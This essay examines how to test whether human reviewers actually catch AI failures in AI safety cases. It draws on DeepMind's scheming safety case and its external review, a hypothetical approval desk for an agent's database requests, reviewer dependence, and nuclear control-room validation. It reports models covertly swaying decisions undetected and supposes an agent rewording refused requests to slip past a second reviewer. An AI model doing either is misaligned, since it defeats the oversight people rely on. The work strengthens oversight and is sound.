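# Testing whether people will catch AI failures: evidence for human backstop claims in AI safety cases

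## Safety cases and the claim that a person will catch the failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator or other outsider checks it for flaws. The method developed in British industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings adopted it later. Safety cases are newer to AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

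A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this brake stops the train within 300 metres". Evidence can be a test record, an inspection report or an operating history. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch of an AI safety case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two.

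*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invented robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The top claim in its safety case is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Half of that allowance goes to harm from malicious people. The rest is split equally between honest mistakes and scheming, which means an AI covertly pursuing an aim that its owners do not share, so the allowance for scheming is 1 in 40,000. Three claims support the argument that scheming will not harm people through the product code: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, the robot's physical limits prevent harm even if the code is bad, and code oversight stops harmful code before it enters the product. Every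 item of evidence for code oversight is marked "to be gathered".

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, and the writers must answer it before they can rely on that step. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is "unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". It identifies a condition that would make the claim false, without proving that the drone will crash. Somebody therefore has to measure the wind at altitude, restrict how high the drone flies, or document the remaining risk and accept it.

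### The person in the argument

Safety cases for AI often rely on the claim that a person will notice an AI failure and stop it before it does harm. This human backstop claim holds only if the person sees the right item, recognises that something is wrong with it, has the power to stop it, and uses that power in time.

The person expected to catch a failure may be a user, an operator or a reviewer, and which one it is matters a good deal. The *user* is the person who uses the output. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot to summarise her lease is expected to spot a wrong notice period before she relies on it, but she has no training and no duty to check anything. The *operator* supervises the running system. An employee of an online shop might watch twenty customer chats that a bot is conducting and be able to take over any of them, but may have only seconds to act. The *reviewer* approves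 or checks the system's work, like a programmer who reads a code change from an AI agent and decides whether it goes in. In principle, she can take as long as she likes over one change, but others are waiting in the queue.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, treats the people who are meant to catch failures as part of the system rather than as an extra layer outside it. Its example of what a developer must assure includes OpenAI's many running copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a related point about a factory line. Management can treat the quality inspector as a separate check or as part of a larger system, but anyone who relies on the inspector to control what leaves the factory has to evaluate the line and the inspector together. If the person is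 a component, a safety case needs evidence of how well that person performs, just as it would for a brake.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programmer above reviews 1,000 code changes from an AI agent, 20 of which contain a real failure.

| | She rejects the change | She approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure (20) | 15 caught | 5 missed |
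| Sound change (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 correctly approved |

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the person notices and stops, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she wrongly rejects, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all the items she sees that are failures, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

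A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a person who rejects everything catches every failure. The base rate of failures also matters. The programmer wrongly rejects only one sound change in twenty, but sound changes are so much more common than faulty ones that only 15 of her 64 rejections are right. The share of correct decisions is also misleading when failures are rare. A colleague who approves all 1,000 changes without reading them is right on 980 and catches no failures, while the programmer is right on 946 and catches 15.

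Real organisations also rarely have all four cells of the table. Their record of rejections contains the 15 and the 49, but nobody has a list of the 5.

### Why a person's presence does not show performance

A reviewer's presence does not establish any of these numbers. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a human approves what the machine has already computed, and they call the result "a veneer of human oversight". They think such arrangements can provide real oversight, but only with deliberate design and an argument that they work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It proposes testing reviewing power directly, by checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation that independent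 judgement requires. Even a reviewer who has all of these can miss failures, for reasons that psychologists knew about long before AI agents.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that a person accepts a wrong answer or skips the check that would have exposed it. Even diligent users learn to trust a system that is right 98 times in 100, and its two wrong answers read as fluently as the rest. Someone who reads the machine's explanation first may also never form her own view, so Barrett and colleagues have RobotCorp withhold the agent's explanation of a code change during the first review. They then raise a defeater against their own fix, because the agent also writes the description attached to the change, which can steer the reviewer's attention just as well.

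Loss of vigilance is the decline in detection of rare events over a long watch. British researchers studied it in the 1940s because radar watchkeepers were missing more targets later in their watch. The shop employee with twenty chats has a similar job, in which an hour can pass without a failure before one bad answer appears among hundreds of good ones. Better AI makes this harder for her, since failures become rarer and she gets less practice at recognising them. Because vigilance declines over time, a catch rate from a fresh volunteer in a twenty-minute session may not hold for an employee in her fourth hour.

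Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps repeating. AI agents often ask permission before they run a command or send a message. If the first thirty-nine requests were harmless and the fortieth looks like them, the person may approve it without reading it. A closely related problem among people who work with alarms is called alert fatigue. Each added request looks like another safeguard, but if nearly all of them are needless, the person learns to approve them, and more requests can mean less oversight. Several studies in 2026 set out to measure how large these effects are for people supervising AI.

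### Google DeepMind's case and its external review

A safety case can depend on the human backstop claim without stating it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming as part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. DeepMind concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. Situational awareness means that a model knows what it is, where it is running and who is watching, and can use that knowledge. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

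The first branch relies implicitly on people catching the failure. It assumes that a model would need the stealth of a top human, even though a mediocre saboteur might do plenty of damage. DeepMind justified this roughly as follows. Ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. The company will oversee its AI systems at least as closely as it oversees employees, and that oversight will work at least as well on the AI systems. So only an AI that matches the most skilled humans at stealth could get through. Without the claim about overseeing AI systems, the argument doesn't support such a high threshold, and a model could fail every test of top-human stealth and still be stealthy enough to get through.

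In April 2026, four months before the RobotCorp example, some of the same people published an outside assessment of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The team of six worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. One of them challenges the reliance on human oversight on five grounds.

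They first object that DeepMind's paper refers to "default oversight" without specifying who reviews what, who can approve or refuse, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how a shutdown would work. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind also asserted the human baseline without demonstrating it. The safety case diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the team found that this evidence was only a short paragraph of assertion. They answered with counter-examples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading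 firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

These examples seriously weaken the premise, though less than the team suggests. Both were mistakes, while DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the team's own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold, and one clear case is enough to refute a flat "cannot", but it doesn't show how often oversight fails.

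The third ground is that AI systems differ from employees in ways that affect oversight. They act faster and at larger scale, and they can produce more than people can realistically review. Many copies share the same weights, so they may fail in the same way at once. A model with superhuman skill in a narrow area, such as coding, might need little concealment to get past a reviewer who does not understand its work. DeepMind had listed several of these points as defeaters to its own case and left them unresolved.

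Human oversight is also likely to be weaker in practice than the argument assumes. It costs money and slows work, review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as AI output, people trust AI more as they get used to it, and companies may relax permission checks to work faster. The team's prediction is plausible but unconfirmed, since they had no view of how Google actually oversees its agents.

The counter-case ends with predictable human failures: automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure, manipulation by the model's own output, and a poor grasp of what the agent can reach. Only this part of the counter-case includes a measurement of people. In DeepMind's own tests of whether a model could covertly sway a decision, models succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time. These rates are a concern for a safety case that relies on oversight, but they come from one experimental task, and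 elsewhere in the review the team warns that persuasion or time pressure could explain such results as well as stealth could.

The review established that DeepMind had not shown its oversight premise to be true, but it did not show the premise to be false. The team ran no experiment on human reviewers and gave no figure for any catch rate, and they state that their counter-cases do not attempt to prove that severe harm will occur. They also held the paper to the standard of a real deployment decision, while admitting that they could not tell whether Google had used it for one. Even if the oversight premise were refuted, the claim that the model lacks situational awareness could still support DeepMind's conclusion. The team judged the evidence for that claim weak too, because nine of the eleven tests all checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file.

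RobotCorp's fictional safety case reused the premise, but Barrett and colleagues withdrew it. They reasoned that nobody could prove it wrong, because it contained no quantity and no measurement was relevant to it, and that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They replaced it with a detection rate against a stated kind of adversary, at a false alarm rate that the developers can tolerate. They have not yet given the detection rate a value.

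Three kinds of evidence could show how often people catch an AI system's failures. User studies have people review the system's work under controlled conditions and count the failures they catch. Barrett and colleagues propose a study that compares reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who do not, and records whether catch rates drop as changes accumulate. Tests with seeded errors place known failures among ordinary items, so evaluators can also count the failures people miss. Red teams go further and deliberately try to get a failure past the person. Field monitoring records what people do once the system is in use, including how often they reject or change its output. It captures real work and real fatigue, but the failures people miss usually go unrecorded.

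## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

The sentence "a human reviews the output" stays true even if the reviewer misses every failure. A testable claim has to predict something that a test could show did not happen. It has to give a number and name the failure, the person who should catch it, the cue that person will see, the time available, the action they take and the effect of that action.

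Engineers at fuel depots work through much the same list. In 2005 petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, north of London, and the vapour exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive drew up with industry and trade unions, lists questions for any depot that relies on a person to stop an overflow. How will the operator be alerted, and will it be obvious which tank is overflowing? Which operator should respond, and where will that person be? How long will diagnosis take? Which valve needs closing, and can someone reach it safely? The list ends by asking whether closing the valve in that time would make much difference, since the gas cloud may already be large even if the operator does everything right.

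### An approval desk for an AI agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work in its customer database. The agent reads records freely, but it must send a request to an approval desk before it deletes, changes or exports any. A request is dangerous if it would destroy customer records or send them outside the company. An automated filter blocks the requests it recognises as dangerous. The remaining 200,000 requests a year reach the desk, where a person accepts or refuses each one. About 1 in 2,000 of these is dangerous, so the desk receives about 100 dangerous requests a year. The company's safety case allows at most 5 of them to be accepted, so the reviewers must catch at least 95%.

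The desk and its numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate the reviewers' workload. Over 250 working days, 200,000 requests come to 800 a day, or 160 for each of five reviewers. If each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, that leaves a little over two minutes per request. Each would meet a dangerous request about once every two and a half weeks.

| Part of the claim | "A human reviews the output" | The approval desk |
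|---|---|---|
| Failure | Any error | A request that would destroy customer records or send them outside the company, and that the filter let through |
| Person | A human | The trained reviewer on shift |
| Cue | The output | The full command and the list of records it would touch |
| Time | Not stated | Two minutes, at 160 requests a day |
| Action | Reviews | Refuses the request |
| Effect | Not stated | The command does not run, now or later |
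| Number | None | At least 95% of dangerous requests refused, and at most 1% of sound ones |

Filling in the right-hand column can expose a failure before anyone runs a test. If the agent asks to run a clean-up script and the screen shows only the script's name, the reviewer has no cue, and her catch rate on such requests will be close to zero however careful she is. The effect of a refusal needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the agent rewords and resends every refused request, and the new request goes to a colleague who doesn't know about the refusal. Even if both reviewers catch 95%, the chance that a dangerous request passes on one of the two attempts is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The desk's log would show many correct refusals, but about ten in every 100 dangerous commands would still run.

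Even the 1% limit on false alarms permits about 2,000 wrong refusals a year, against 95 right ones.

The writers also have to settle whether "at most 5" means a yearly average or a ceiling for every single year. A 95% catch rate is enough for an average of 5 but not for a ceiling, because reviewers who truly catch 95% would by chance let more than five through in nearly four years out of ten. The arithmetic below treats 5 as an average.

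### Notice, diagnose, decide, act

The catch rate depends on a sequence of steps in which a reviewer has to notice something odd, diagnose it as dangerous, decide to refuse, and act on that decision in time.

Suppose that the reviewers notice something odd in 97% of the dangerous requests. When they have noticed something, they diagnose the danger correctly 98% of the time. When they have diagnosed it, they decide to refuse 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% they give way, perhaps because a manager is waiting for the job to finish. When they have decided to refuse, the refusal takes hold 99% of the time. Each of these figures looks comfortable, but the catch rate is their product:

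0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93

Seven dangerous requests go through instead of five. To reach 95%, the four steps would need to average about 98.7% each.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it, and a test can easily break this condition. If an experimenter hands reviewers a dangerous request and asks "what is wrong with this?", the reviewers don't have to notice the problem themselves. The resulting diagnosis rate includes requests they would never have stopped at, so it can't simply be multiplied by the other figures. A test that follows each request from arrival to refusal avoids this problem because it measures the catch rate directly. Measuring the steps separately is still useful because it shows the company what to fix. Better training may improve diagnosis, but it won't help a reviewer who correctly identifies the danger and feels unable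 to refuse the request.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses coarser categories in its guidance for estimating human error. Its analysts classify a failure as one of diagnosis, action or both, adjust the error probability for working conditions, and then account for dependence on earlier failures.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what has to go right for human oversight of AI to work. Twenty researchers developed the framework after a seminar in Germany in 2025. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that people have been assigned to the role, trained and given a place in the organisation. It judges effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, approval staff who never change an outcome provide no effective oversight, however many requests they read.

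Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant cue must be available to the overseer, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. With the clean-up script at the approval desk, the cue is not available. A reviewer who skims past the word "export" in a long command fails to detect the cue, and one who reads it but takes the outside address for a company server misinterprets it. The distinction matters because a low rate of noticing could result from what the screen shows or from how the reviewer responds to it.

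They add two preconditions for intervention. The first is the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness to act and coordination with others who share the job. The second is whether intervening is feasible at that moment, given its cost, the effort it takes and how often people have to do it. A reviewer with full authority to refuse may still hesitate if each refusal means half an hour of paperwork.

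The paper also contains a template for writing all of this down, which the group filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, for example, the group found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. This suggests that the template helps people find gaps in an oversight plan. But the group did not measure whether anyone caught more failures afterwards, and the template has no target catch rate, so a company could complete it and still have no claim that a test could refute.

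### The failures that the filter has already missed

The claim covers only failures "that the filter let through", so the safety case needs a test that measures the conditional catch rate, which is the person's catch rate on failures that the other safeguards missed.

Suppose that the agent makes 400 dangerous requests a year, of which the filter blocks 300 and passes 100 to the desk. Before the filter goes live, the company tests its reviewers on all 400. They catch 380, so the company writes 95% into the safety case. But the filter blocks the obvious cases, which are mostly easy for people too. If the reviewers caught 299 of the 300 that the filter blocks and 81 of the 100 that it passes, their conditional catch rate is only 81%. Once the desk is running, 19 dangerous requests go through each year.

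The test's only flaw was its selection of requests. The size of the error depends on how much the reviewers and the filter have trouble with the same requests, which researchers have only recently begun to measure for people and automated monitors. The requests that the filter misses could also be easier for reviewers to catch, since a person may easily spot a request that makes no business sense but contains no forbidden command. A company cannot know whether these requests are harder or easier for its reviewers until it tests them on requests that its own filter passed. Changing the filter also changes the mix of requests that reviewers see, so the old catch rate no longer applies.

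### Why two reviewers are not independent

If each reviewer misses 20% of the dangerous requests, the desk could require two approvals, so that a dangerous request would go through only if both reviewers missed it. If their misses were independent, that would happen 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the desk would meet its target even though each reviewer alone would fall far short of it.

The reviewers' misses are independent only if knowing that one missed a request tells you nothing about whether the other did. That's implausible even for two people who never speak to each other, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous requests are hard and each reviewer misses 80% of them, while each misses 5% of the 80 easy ones. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%. But both miss 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the hard requests and a fraction of one easy request, so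 about 13 dangerous requests go through instead of the 4 that independence would predict.

People also influence each other. Hospitals have long asked two staff members to check risky drugs. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a summary of research on the practice, raises the possibility that such checks are never truly independent in practice. A checker who expects a particular answer tends to confirm it, and people defer to senior colleagues or assume that somebody else will catch the mistake. In another article, Patient Safety Solutions reports that supervisors in other industries have an error rate of 10% or higher when checking other people's work, though these checks are usually not independent. It also reports a study in which the odds of a medication error were about 29% lower when staff double-checked voluntarily. So a second person can help, although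 staff who choose to double-check may be more careful anyway.

Nuclear engineers have formulas for this. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition, NUREG/CR-1278, 1983) presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Analysts using THERP pick one of five levels of dependence between two human tasks, according to how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. They apply the same formulas to one person's successive tasks and to a second person who checks the first. Each level's formula gives the probability that the second person misses a failure the first has already missed, based on N, the probability that the second person would miss it if the two were independent. Here are the results for N = 0.2, with the first reviewer also missing 20% of failures.

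| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss probability | With N = 0.2 | Both miss | Within the 5% allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4.0% | Yes |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | Just |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | No |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% | No |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | No |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five formulas as a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence and N is the second person's usual miss rate. In a share a of the cases the second person is certain to repeat the miss, and in the rest they miss at their usual rate. The degree is 5% for low dependence, one in seven for moderate and one half for high. For the approval desk, the joint miss rate stays within 5% only if a is below about 6%. The two-reviewer claim therefore depends on a, which the company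 has probably never measured.

It can't safely take the number from THERP either. According to Yang and Park, the handbook assigned its degrees of dependence without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from the performance of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%. Even the lowest estimate is above THERP's moderate level and would put the desk's joint miss rate at 7.2%.

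Those estimates are shaky, and Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail 1 time in 1,000, but students failed the preceding tasks 6% to 33% of the time. If the true independent rate were 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from about 20% to about 11%. The experiment also tested successive actions by one operator, so it is weak evidence about two people at an approval desk. The results still suggest that THERP's middle levels may be too optimistic.

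The NRC has since moved to a newer model, published in 2021, in which analysts work out how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. This applies to the approval desk, where a dangerous request that the first reviewer misses reaches the second reviewer marked as approved by a colleague. Hiding that mark would remove one source of dependence, but requests that are hard to judge would still be hard for both reviewers.

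A better response may be to improve each reviewer instead of adding more. Two reviewers meet the 5% limit if each misses no more than about 17% at moderate dependence, or about 9% at high dependence. Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. Two people who each wrongly refuse 1% of sound requests could together refuse nearly 2%, which would violate the other half of the desk's claim.

### How much credit process safety gives a person

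Chemical and oil companies have faced the same problem for decades, for example when a safety argument depends on somebody closing a valve when an alarm sounds as a tank fills. They commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which analysts estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. A safeguard that fails one time in ten cuts the risk by a factor of ten, so analysts give it a credit of ten.

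*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft annex to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and an operator should shut off the steam, which the analysts assume cuts the accident rate by a factor of ten. They allow another factor of ten for an automatic temperature control, and further factors for a relief valve, control of ignition sources and restricted access to the area. Together, these layers lower the estimate to one accident in ten million years. The analysts give the operator credit only because the alarm runs through a different controller from the temperature control. For an accident that starts with a failure of the steam control itself, they remove the credit for that control. The conditional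 catch rate follows the same rule, since it gives a safeguard no credit for a failure that has already defeated it.

The common credit for an operator's response to an alarm is ten. HSE's fuel storage guidance caps the credit at ten, citing a clause of the British edition of IEC 61511, but the cap applies when the alarm runs through the plant's ordinary control system. It therefore reflects how far engineers trust that system as well as the operator. HSE's *Control systems*, a guide to assessing hazardous sites, gives a separate figure for the operator. In a well-designed system, people typically assume that the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care in alarm design, instructions and training, and with monitoring of all three, one in a hundred "may be achievable".

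HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides alarms into two classes at a factor of ten. A company may claim more than ten, but the alarm and the operator then count as a safety instrumented system, for which the standard has much heavier design, testing and documentation requirements. The draft annex gives a wider range. It puts the failure probability at 0.01 for a trained person without stress and at 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. Companies also disagree. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, reports that some give alarms no credit and others give a factor of up to 100.

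The conditions matter more than the number. According to HSE's guidance, the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure started the trouble, and the operator must have enough time to bring the process to a safe stop. For alarms that carry a safety claim, the operator needs training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The alarm should stay in view while it is active, and the company should state and verify the workload and performance it claims. HSE gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that an operator response they have credited has a 90% chance of success.

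### Whether the limit should apply to AI

A reviewer who catches 95% of failures misses 1 in 20, so the approval desk is claimed to cut the failures that get through by a factor of 20. That is twice the risk reduction typically credited to an operator. It lies between HSE's typical figure and its best one, in the range where a chemical plant would have to treat the alarm and its operator as a safety system and provide the evidence required of one.

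The argument for applying the limit to AI is that the reviewers' job looks harder than the plant operator's. The operator learns from an alarm that something is wrong and follows a response fixed in advance. The reviewer has no signal showing which of 2,000 requests is the dangerous one, so she must judge each of them. HSE asks extra questions about staffing and other duties when a depot relies on people to detect an overflow rather than only respond to an alarm. The check is also less independent if the agent writes the description that the reviewer reads, because the source of the failure then shapes the evidence she uses to detect it. On this view, a limit of ten is generous, and a company that claims 20 without data is claiming more than a plant could for an easier task.

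The figure may not suit the approval desk, though, because it is a convention for plants and nobody derived it from people reviewing AI. It is also meant for safeguards that rarely act. HSE states a system's reliability as a probability of failure per demand only if the system has to act no more than about once a year, whereas the desk receives 100 dangerous requests a year. A plant may wait decades for a real overflow, so its engineers need a default number. The company could instead test its reviewers on hundreds of dangerous requests, although demonstrating a rate as high as 95% takes many such trials.

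A single cap also hides differences between failures. The same reviewer might stop nearly every mass deletion but almost never stop a slow leak of records, so one averaged factor would give too little credit for the first and far too much for the second. People can also start claiming a default value without evidence that it applies. HSE's fuel storage guidance warns, about a related kind of probability, that people often take values from the literature and ignore the caveats attached to them.

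I think the stronger position is to use the limit as a check on untested claims and let measurements override it in either direction.

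## How nuclear regulators test control-room crews

Before a new nuclear control room goes into service, the NRC expects the company responsible for it to show that real crews can run the plant safely from it. The main test, integrated system validation, covers equipment, software, procedures and people together. Licensed operators work through staged emergencies in a full simulator of the control room, and evaluators compare the results with criteria the company set beforehand.

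The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why testing the parts separately isn't enough. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, a tank whose water level the operators used to judge how much water the reactor system held. Water drained out, the pressure fell, and water around the reactor core boiled. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the gauge correctly showed a high level there while the core was losing its cooling. The operators concluded that the system held too much water. One operator later testified that he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the failures that the designers had foreseen.

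*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997, NUREG/CR-6393), a report for the NRC, recounts this accident to show what complex systems demand of operators. It argues that a plant's performance emerges from how its parts interact, so nobody can infer it from the reliability of each part.

The company runs the test, and NRC staff review it against the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3, 2012), which is guidance rather than law. The company has to submit the actual scenarios, measures and pass criteria, because the staff do not accept a plan to work out the method later.

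### Before the crews arrive

Validation comes late in a twelve-element review. By then the company has divided the work between people and machines, analysed the tasks, set staffing levels, designed the displays, and written the procedures and training. Two checks on the design come next. The first compares what each task needs with what the control room provides, and records any display that is missing, too imprecise or unnecessary, since unnecessary ones add clutter. The second compares the design with ergonomic guidelines. The company should fix every significant problem from these checks before it brings in a crew.

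An approval desk could follow the same order. The company can check whether a screen shows only a script's name by looking at it, without testing any reviewers.

The company also has to identify the human actions that matter most. It uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors into an estimate of how often serious accidents would happen. Analysts vary the assumed probability of one error and see how much the estimate changes. According to O'Hara and colleagues, the scenarios should test every human action that the analysis shows to be important to risk.

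The risk model assumes that the crew will diagnose the problem in a certain way and act in time. Its error probabilities often come from methods such as THERP. The NRC wants the validation to check the assumptions behind the important actions before analysts calculate the final risk figures.

### Choosing the emergencies

A company cannot test its crews on every situation they might face, so it chooses a sample. The sample should include ordinary operations such as startup and shutdown, failed instruments, lost displays, power cuts, major accidents, and some events more severe than the plant's design assumes. O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, point out that designers plan for a single failure but that multiple failures are common in practice.

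Some scenarios must go beyond what the procedures cover. The NRC's example is a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor side leak into the clean side. Radiation monitors there would normally reveal the leak. If they have failed too, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, and has to diagnose the leak from its knowledge of the plant.

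Simulated emergencies should also expose crews to heavy workloads, sudden bursts of activity after quiet periods, and, as far as possible, the fatigue of a night shift. Some scenarios should be designed to provoke mistakes, so that evaluators can see whether the crew recovers.

The company wants to pass, so it has a reason to choose emergencies its crews will handle well. The NRC therefore warns against filling the sample with scenarios that can only end well, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that follow the textbook accidents the procedures were written for. A company testing an approval desk could make the same mistake by using mostly mass deletions and few slow leaks of records.

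Each scenario needs a script that sets the plant's starting state, when each failure happens, how many staff are on shift and when the exercise ends. When a crew phones a technician elsewhere in the plant, a member of the test team answers, using prepared replies as far as possible. Improvised replies could give one crew a hint that another did not get.

### The simulator and the crews

The simulator has to reproduce the whole control room, including displays that no scenario requires, because an operator in a real emergency has to find the right screen among many others. Layout, lighting and noise should match the real room, and the plant model should respond as the plant would, with the same delays. The company checks all of this before the test. Actions elsewhere in the plant may need their own simulator or mock-up if they are important, involve complex equipment and depend on critical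 timing. For other actions, analysis on paper may be enough.

The participants should be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, because operators will run the plant. They should vary in experience, age and qualifications as the real workforce does, and the test should include the smallest crew allowed on a shift. The NRC excludes anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are good. O'Hara and Wachtel also warn against relying only on volunteers.

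Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they must not rehearse the test scenarios. They should know the control room as well as an experienced operator does, without knowing what is about to go wrong.

Hiding the scenario from the evaluators is harder. O'Hara and colleagues recommended a double-blind procedure where possible, so that neither the crew nor its observers would know what to expect. The 2012 revision calls only for test procedures that minimise bias. Pedro Trueba Alonso works for Tecnatom, a Spanish company that has run such validations. In a paper for a 2015 workshop of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, however, he writes that observers work most efficiently when they know in advance what will happen and what the crew should do.

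An observer who doesn't know which steps are due can easily overlook one that the crew skips. But knowing the steps can also make her score too generously or unintentionally give the crew a hint. The simulator's log reduces this problem for anything it can record, such as when a valve closed, but it doesn't help with judgements about how well the crew understood the situation.

The assignment and order of scenarios can also distort the result. If the least experienced crews get the hardest emergencies, nobody can tell whether a poor result came from the crew or the emergency. Validations have too few crews for random assignment to even this out, so the company balances the assignment by hand, giving each crew a similar mix of scenarios and varying the order. For example, three crews can each run the same three scenarios, with each scenario coming first for one crew, second for another and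 third for the last.

### Measures, pass marks and discrepancies

The most direct measure of safety is the state of the plant, such as whether the core stayed covered and whether any limit was exceeded. But a skilled crew can often make up for a bad design, so the plant may stay safe while the operators are close to being overwhelmed. Evaluators therefore measure several other things:

- **Tasks.** How long each action took, which required actions the crew omitted, and which wrong ones it took. Evaluators also record the effort spent on finding and arranging screens.
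- **Situation awareness.** How closely the crew's picture of the plant matches its real condition. At Three Mile Island the picture was wrong, and the damage to the plant followed.
- **Workload.** How much the job demands, often judged from the operators' own ratings.
- **Physical fit.** Whether people can see the displays and reach the controls while doing the job.

The company decides in advance which measures determine a pass and which only help explain the result. It also has to justify each pass mark, and the NRC recognises four sources for doing so. The first is engineering analysis, which may show, for instance, that cooling must start within a certain time. The others are comparison with one existing system that is accepted as safe, norms drawn from many earlier systems, and expert judgement. The approval desk's 95% comes from the first source, since it follows from the limit of 5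 accepted dangerous requests a year. Workload rarely has such a limit, so its pass mark tends to rest on comparison or expert judgement.

Just meeting the passing mark is not enough. The NRC asks for a margin of error because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

When performance falls short of a criterion, the company records a human engineering discrepancy, a documented problem with how the design suits the people using it. If the shortfall is on a pass/fail measure, the company must resolve it before the design can be accepted. It must also correct other discrepancies that threaten safety, unless it can justify leaving a less severe one uncorrected. The company must consider whether several small problems add up to a serious one, and whether one problem is a sign of others. For example, several wrong labels on one panel might call for a check of labels everywhere.

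A correction normally goes through the same kind of check that found the problem, and the company has to make sure it hasn't created a new problem. Suppose reviewers at the approval desk miss an export because the outside address runs off the edge of the screen. The company should widen the display and run the test again with new requests, and preferably new reviewers, since the first group now knows to look for the address.

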